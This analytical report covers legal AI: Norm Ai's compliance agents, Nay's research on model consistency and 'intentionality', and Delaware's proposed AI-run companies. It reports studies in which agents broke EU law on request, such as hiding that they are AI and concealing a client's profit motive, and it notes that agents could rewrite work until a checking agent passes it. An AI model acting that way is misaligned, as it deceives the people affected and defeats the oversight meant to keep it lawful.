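| GPT-5 | 90% (GPT-5) | 89% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 88% (GPT-5 Mini) | 84% (GPT-5.4 Mini) |

Anthropic's models became more consistent and OpenAI's did not. The Lab has not published how many questions it asked, but even with 1,000, the one-point drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

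The Lab has not published its questions, its formula for consistency or its test for whether two answers agree, so 90% consistency could mean different things. Suppose a bank's staff asked a model the same yes-or-no question 1,000 times. If 90% is the share of answers that match the most common one, about 100 answers would differ from it. If 90% is the chance that any two answers match, only about 53 would differ. The chart's label, "Answer Consistency Across Turns", also doesn't make clear whether the models answered afresh each time or later in the same conversation, where they could see their earlier answers.

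*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes an independent study with a clearer method. The study ran each task 1,000 times on four models, with settings chosen to make the answers as consistent as possible. Consistency was 97% to 100% on multiple-choice questions, 17% to 61% on complex legal analysis, and below 26% for every model on complex research tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4, which appears in both studies, scored 80% in Norm Ai's chart and 57% on the independent study's complex tasks, where it was the best of the four models. The independent test was stricter, because both the reasoning and the outcome had to match. Scores evidently depend so much on the task and the definition of consistency that Norm Ai's percentages mean little without them. Still, the inconsistency is real. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) also found that leading models,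 given exactly the same text at their least random setting, sometimes gave different answers about which party should win.

A model can also be consistently wrong, so a high score doesn't show that its answers are good. People are inconsistent too, but a National Law Review article argues that their inconsistency tends to follow patterns, such as those tied to a judge's politics, while a model's is random. Users can detect random variation by asking several times and comparing the answers, though this costs more and won't catch an error the model makes every time. The article also recommends splitting long questions into short ones and having a person review the output.

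Norm Ai sells agents that lawyers build and supervise, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the latest models are not ready for high-stakes legal work. The study tested only the underlying models, so it doesn't show that Norm Ai's agents are more consistent. It also predates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026.

### Scores for "intentionality"

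The Lab's other study examines whether AI agents behave as if they have intentions. Criminal, contract and injury law often depend on what someone intended, and courts infer this from conduct because they cannot observe it directly. In *The legal infrastructure for AI agents*, Nay (2026) argues that the law could treat an agent's apparent intentions the same way, without deciding that the agent is conscious or a legal person.

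Experts scored Anthropic's models on how independently they acted, how persistently they pursued a goal, and how far they led others to rely on them or to believe they had agreed to something. They also scored how far a model departed from its original instructions while still pursuing a recognizable aim. The average score rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

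Nay's article doesn't give the scale, the number of experts, the tasks or how closely the experts agreed. Some of the increase may come from model size rather than two years of progress, because Anthropic's Opus models are larger than its Haiku models.

A high score is not clearly good for alignment, because persistence makes an agent useful but also makes it harder to control when it departs from its instructions. The study may help courts decide who is responsible for what an agent does, but it does not measure whether the agent understands or obeys the law.

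### Knowing the law and obeying it

In the tax paper, Nay and colleagues write that agents with a better understanding of the law "are more likely to be aligned with society", and that tests of legal understanding can therefore help assess an agent's safety. But a model can know the law and still break it, and tests of legal knowledge don't show whether a model can follow rules. The research list in Legal AGI Lab's *AI Agents are Becoming Intentional* includes a 2023 paper on that question, *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*

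Legal knowledge can also help someone defeat a law's purpose. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models could analyze and invent ways to reduce US taxes, and one model found an apparently new strategy. They hope tax agencies will use this ability against abuse, but a wealthy taxpayer's advisers could also use it to avoid tax.

Nay's lobbying experiment contains a small example of the problem. Writing for a drug company about a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices, text-davinci-003 first produced a letter supporting negotiation. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and that the letter should claim broader reasons for its requests. The new letter hid the profit motive as instructed, and asked Medicare to consider research and marketing costs in the name of fairness.

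The most direct evidence comes from *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026). The foundation placed agents in simulated businesses, with access to tools such as email and customer records, and asked them to do things that would break European Union law on AI or data protection. In one scenario, an executive asks an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. An agent passed if it refused the illegal part. On average, models passed 31% of the time.

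Aithos then told the agents which country they were in and instructed them to follow EU law. It also gave them the text of the law and examples of violations, including the kinds the scenarios tested. The average share of runs that complied with the law rose to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

The title of the Aithos article makes the agents sound more lawless than they were. The agents received a general instruction to obey the law and a specific instruction that conflicted with it, and they usually followed the specific one. As a reader commented, they did not decide on their own to break the law. Another reader replied that such a conflict could easily arise in a company where the legal department writes the general instruction and the marketing department makes the request. Nay wants public law for this kind of situation.

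The experiment doesn't fully separate failures of knowledge from failures of obedience, because an agent may know a rule but not notice that it applies. Asking each model separately whether the requested act was legal would have helped distinguish them. Still, the examples made ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

Aithos also compared the agents' behavior with their developers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 violated Anthropic's policy in 2% of runs, while Grok 4.3 violated its developer's policy in 79%. The exact figures are uncertain because AI judges made these assessments without a lawyer's review and the policies differ. But a gap this large is probably due more to how the developers trained the models than to how well the models can read a policy.

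Nay recognizes the distinction in the fiduciary paper, where he imagines a client who tells an AI financial adviser to "serve as a fiduciary to me". He assumes that research has already shown that the model understands the duty and that it acts accordingly across many simulations. His experiments tested only whether models understand the duty. The Aithos tests simulate behavior, though with specific European rules instead of a fiduciary standard, and they suggest that legal instructions help but fall far short of ensuring obedience.

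Legal understanding is therefore more useful as a minimum requirement than as a measure of alignment. A model must recognize violations to avoid them reliably, but it may still commit one it recognizes when a user asks. This is a serious problem for an AI that is supposed to check its own conduct. It is less serious when a separate model checks the first one's work, the other use that Nay and colleagues describe, because the checker doesn't have to carry out the user's request. Aithos ran its tests without separate checkers or human reviewers, so its results don't show how many of the violations they would have stopped.

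## How Norm Ai turns regulations into checks on people and AI agents

Norm Ai's compliance agents are separate checkers of this kind. They first checked documents written by people, and the company now offers the same method for checking AI agents.

### From regulation to decision tree

According to Norm Ai's Series A announcement, its engineers and lawyers represent regulations and company policies as decision trees, using a language they developed for the purpose. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Large language models turn the tree into a program that can run on a document. Norm Ai doesn't explain in the announcement what the tree and the model each do, but most likely the tree determines which questions come up and what follows from each answer, while the model reads the document and answers the questions.

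The agent then reports what it found. Nay said at the company's launch that its agents "pinpoint what may be problematic with what regulation", so that compliance staff can see the legal basis. According to Norm Ai, staff can check the work at any level of detail. A reviewer who disagrees with the verdict can look for the answer that caused it, which is an advantage over asking a chatbot whether a brochure is legal. The tree also splits a long legal question into short ones, which tends to make a model's answers more consistent.

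Lawyers build the agents on Leap, the Legal Engineering Automation Platform, which Norm Ai described in March 2025. Nay told the American Arbitration Association that most of these legal engineers join after about five years at a law firm. They build, test and refine agents full time and don't practice law. They don't have to start from scratch with each regulation, because they have reusable modules for common types of compliance work, according to Valdich, Zec and colleagues in *Investing in Norm Ai to Transform Regulatory Compliance with Generative AI*, an account by the bank Citi's venture arm. Norm Ai also supplements the regulations with its own information, they write, including about what is normal in an industry.

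In 2023, Nay proposed in Law Informs Code that an AI learn a standard from thousands of court decisions. With a decision tree, a lawyer instead decides what the regulation requires and writes it down, and the agent applies that reading. Such readings can vary, as they did when 52 programmers encoded the same speed limits. But a compliance officer can inspect a tree much more easily than what a model has learned from court decisions.

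Norm Ai's announcements include no sample decision tree and no error rates. Nay says the company benchmarks its agents to learn what they can and can't do, but describes that work as proprietary. The account of these trees dates from 2024. The March 2025 announcement and Nay's 2026 interview don't mention them, so the current agents may work differently.

A buyer would need to know how often an agent misses violations and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents break a rule, and an agent catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the documents that are fine. Compliance staff would receive 140 flagged documents, 95 of them false alarms, and five violations would pass unflagged. Staff could catch those five by reading every document, but would miss them if they read only the flagged ones to save time.

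### A fund advertisement with a 12% return

The first agents checked compliance with content rules for asset managers, broker-dealers and insurers, so checking an advertisement is a typical task. The following tree is an illustration, not one of Norm Ai's.

An investment adviser advertises a private fund's gross return (before fees) of 12% a year but doesn't give its net return (after fees). If the fund charges 2% of assets and then a fifth of the remaining profit, investors keep about 8%.

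The SEC's Marketing Rule covers such advertisements. An adviser who shows gross performance must also show net performance at least as prominently, calculated over the same period and by the same method. In March 2025 SEC staff relaxed this requirement for the return on part of a portfolio, such as a single holding. The adviser may now show only the gross return for that part if the advertisement labels it as gross, gives both gross and net returns for the whole portfolio, and meets some further conditions.

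| Question | Answer here | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the Marketing Rule cover this document? | Yes | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Does it show a gross return? | Yes, 12% | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Is that the return of the whole fund? | Yes | Go to question 4 (if not, apply the 2025 guidance) |
| 4. Is there a net return, equally prominent, for the same period and by the same method? | No | Report a likely violation, then go to question 5 |
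| 5. Is the choice of results and periods fair and balanced? | Unclear | Ask a person to decide |

The agent would report that the 12% figure lacks a matching net return and cite the provision that requires one. A compliance officer would then confirm the problem and send the advertisement back, or explain why the agent is wrong.

Question 4 works as a rule, and a model should rarely get it wrong, because anyone can see whether the number is on the page. But if the tree itself is wrong, the model can answer its question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. If the lawyer had written only "is net performance shown?", an advertisement with the 8% in a tiny footnote would pass. If nobody had updated the tree since March 2025, it would flag a single holding's gross return that the staff now allow.

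Question 5 works as a standard. Suppose the adviser adds the 8% in large type but shows only the three years after a market crash. The advertisement passes question 4 but may still mislead investors. A lawyer could add a question about crashes, but advisers have many other ways to choose a flattering period. If the model has to judge fairness itself, it may give different answers on different runs. It may also treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule, as models sometimes did in the study of reasonableness by Patel and colleagues. The model may also lack the facts. If the adviser left out a bad year, the advertisement may not reveal the omission, and even an agent with perfect legal judgment would need the fund's records to find it.

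### Agents that check other agents

The same tree could check the advertisement if an AI agent had written it. In 2024 Norm Ai described an "overlay" that would keep AI-generated content and AI-driven actions within a company's policies. By July 2026 the company was reporting that legal teams increasingly used its agents to supervise other legal AI agents, as a second check before a person sees the work (Dotson, 2026, *Norm Ai nabs $120M at $1.2B valuation*).

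Nay argues that fixed guardrails worked well enough for simpler AI systems, but that agents that write marketing, talk to clients or give investment advice need other agents to check them. Norm Ai has not named a client that uses supervisory agents to check such AI agents, or published results from clients that use them on legal work.

Checking an agent's actions is harder than checking a brochure, because some actions that are harmless individually can be illegal in combination. For example, US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A checker that looked at each deposit separately would approve them all.

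If the checker explains each rejection, an agent can also keep rewriting its work until it passes. The work may then pass without complying with the law, much as the robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping the ball. If the agent and the checker run on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes. The announcements don't explain how Norm Ai deals with any of these problems.

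### Rules written for AI

Some rules apply specifically to AI. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that increase with a system's risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. US financial regulators have mostly explained how existing rules apply to AI. FINRA, which oversees brokers, reminded its members in June 2024 that its rules apply when they use generative AI.

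The tools described in Norm Ai's early funding announcements and Nay's 2026 interview check marketing content, agreements and other business material. These sources mention no product for the AI Act or the NIST framework. The tools are useful for financial regulators' existing rules, since an agent can check an advertisement whether a person or an AI wrote it. The company's broader claims are ambitions. Valdich and colleagues describe a goal of automating compliance decisions for everything people and AI agents do, in every industry, but in 2024 the agents covered only several key US laws and regulations.

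Decision trees would also fit AI-specific rules less well. Much of the AI Act concerns how a company designed, tested and documented a high-risk system. An agent could check that the documentation has all the required parts, but not that the system performs as documented. The NIST framework lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so an agent could check only whether the organization had followed its own policy.

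### Blocking an action and enforcing the law

In Law Informs Code, Nay reserves the systematic enforcement of law for human government. An agent that blocks an advertisement, or stops another agent from making a payment, comes closer to enforcement than one that only advises a compliance officer by flagging a problem.

The agent probably still stays within Nay's limit if the firm chose to install it and a person can overrule it. Compliance officers already refuse to approve advertisements without being regarded as part of the government. The agent imposes no penalty, and the SEC and the courts keep the final say on what the law means.

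A regulator could change this by requiring firms to install blocking agents, since the software would then enforce the law for the government. Wide voluntary use could have a similar effect. If most large asset managers relied on the same tree, one company's reading of "fair and balanced" would determine which advertisements investors see. Borderline cases would rarely reach a regulator or judge who could correct that reading, and courts would issue fewer of the decisions that Nay wants AI to learn from.

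The human override also matters only if people use it. Valdich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the agents worked mainly alongside people, but that Norm Ai expected them to work autonomously one day.

### Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI

Norm Ai is also involved in making law for AI agents. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", Nay and the Vanderbilt law professor Daniel Gervais argued that several US states have no clear legal barrier to a company run by an AI agent without a person in charge. In 2026, Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced a plan to give such companies their own legal form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. The state would test AICs in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive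 some rules.

Delaware's choices matter well beyond the state, because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered there. The draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dates from June 2 and contains these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Owner | A single "member", which during the trial must be a Delaware company or other organization |
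| Funding | The member must put in cash at the start and add more whenever the AIC needs it |
| Management | An AI agent runs the business and records every action it takes |
| Liability | The member doesn't owe the AIC's debts, with exceptions for underfunding, fraud, willful lawbreaking and business outside the AIC's stated purpose |
| Admission | A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, decides |
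| Customers | Organizations only, which must first learn that the AIC is a temporary test without the state's endorsement |
| Excluded business | Banking |
| Duration | Up to 24 months for each test and 30 months for the program |

Under the draft, courts would also presume that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that it knew any fact it could derive from its training. This would settle the question of intent, which Nay's Legal AGI Lab studies with its intentionality scores.

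Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez call democratically made law "the ultimate source of AI alignment", but the Delaware trial would mainly test who pays when an AI causes harm, which Law Informs Code didn't cover. Applicants would have to describe the risks, explain how they would end the test and swear that they can shut the agent down. In 2023 Nay wanted developers to show that an AI understood the law before releasing it. The draft doesn't require this, although the committee could add it.

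### Objections to the liability shield

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, who writes on the Business Law Prof Blog, questions whether an AIC would protect its owner. Jenkins doesn't give Lipton's reasons, but one reason for doubt is that the draft requires the member to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities and lets a creditor enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million loses a $10 million lawsuit. The member doesn't owe the $10 million directly, yet may have to pay enough into the AIC to cover it. Courts would have to decide whether this duty or the liability shield prevails.

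Victims might still go unpaid. The member that must fund the AIC is itself an organization, and its owners often have their own shield, so the AIC can get no more from it than the money it has. Applicants must prove that they have adequate capital when they apply, but a large enough loss could exhaust it. The shield may be weaker outside Delaware. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in a lawyer's newsletter called The Innovation Attorney, raises the question of whether another state's courts would honor it when one of that state's residents sues.

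Others ask whether owners should have a shield at all. Jenkins wonders why anyone would protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker considers the shield too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worries about "outsourcing liability", and Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for handling the harm AICs might do.

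Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state wants to define where liability falls, not remove it. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive to join the trial. He compared it to the protection owners of any limited liability company have.

The comparison holds for owners, and the draft is stricter than the law for ordinary companies, since the member must keep funding the AIC and the AI agent must record every action. But when a human manager commits fraud or negligently injures someone, the victim can often sue the manager as well as the company. An AI manager has no money to pay damages, so the victim has one fewer defendant. The trial's limit on customers reduces the risk because organizations can read the warnings and negotiate, but a bystander harmed by an AIC can't do either.

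Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also argue that a ban would fail, and that AI-run businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous networks unless they can operate accountably in the United States. This is a good reason to give victims an identifiable company to sue, but a weaker reason for a voluntary trial. Owners who want to avoid the courts can choose not to apply, so officials would learn most about the companies least likely to hide.

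The public might learn less than Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's promise of a test "in daylight" suggests. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft exempts the records that companies submit from Delaware's public-records law. The committee would still have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, and could publish results earlier.

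### Norm Ai's interest and the bill's status

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan was written by the official who would run the trial and the founder of a company that helped design it. Norm Ai, which sells agents that check other agents, could gain a new market, because an AIC would need a reliable record of what its agent did and evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. The Innovation Attorney describes Norm Ai's technology as a good fit, though its account of a layer that checks every action in real time goes beyond what the company has announced. It adds that if such a layer failed unnoticed, an unauthorized contract would probably still bind the AIC.

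The draft doesn't require anyone to buy supervisory software. It is unclear how much Norm Ai contributed to it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership to develop the "framework for industry engagement". Zeberkiewicz, who drafted most of the bill, works for the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. The Delaware Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it pays Norm Ai or what written agreements they have.

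The op-ed identifies Nay as Norm Ai's chief executive and invites other companies to help develop the framework, but it doesn't discuss the conflict of interest. Delaware also has a financial interest, because taxes and fees from companies registered there supply about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would be a "huge benefit".

All of this is consistent with Nay's rule that only people should make law, since human legislators would still vote on the bill. It is closer to ordinary industry influence over regulation, which Kolt and colleagues use as a comparison when they warn about AI's influence on law.

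As of November 19, 2026, the bill was a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly. Legislators expect to consider it after they return in January, and it needs three-fifths of each chamber because it creates a tax. Congress may also intervene. On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programs. Democrats take control of Congress on January 3 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so Comer will lose the chairmanship and the new majority will decide whether to continue the inquiry.
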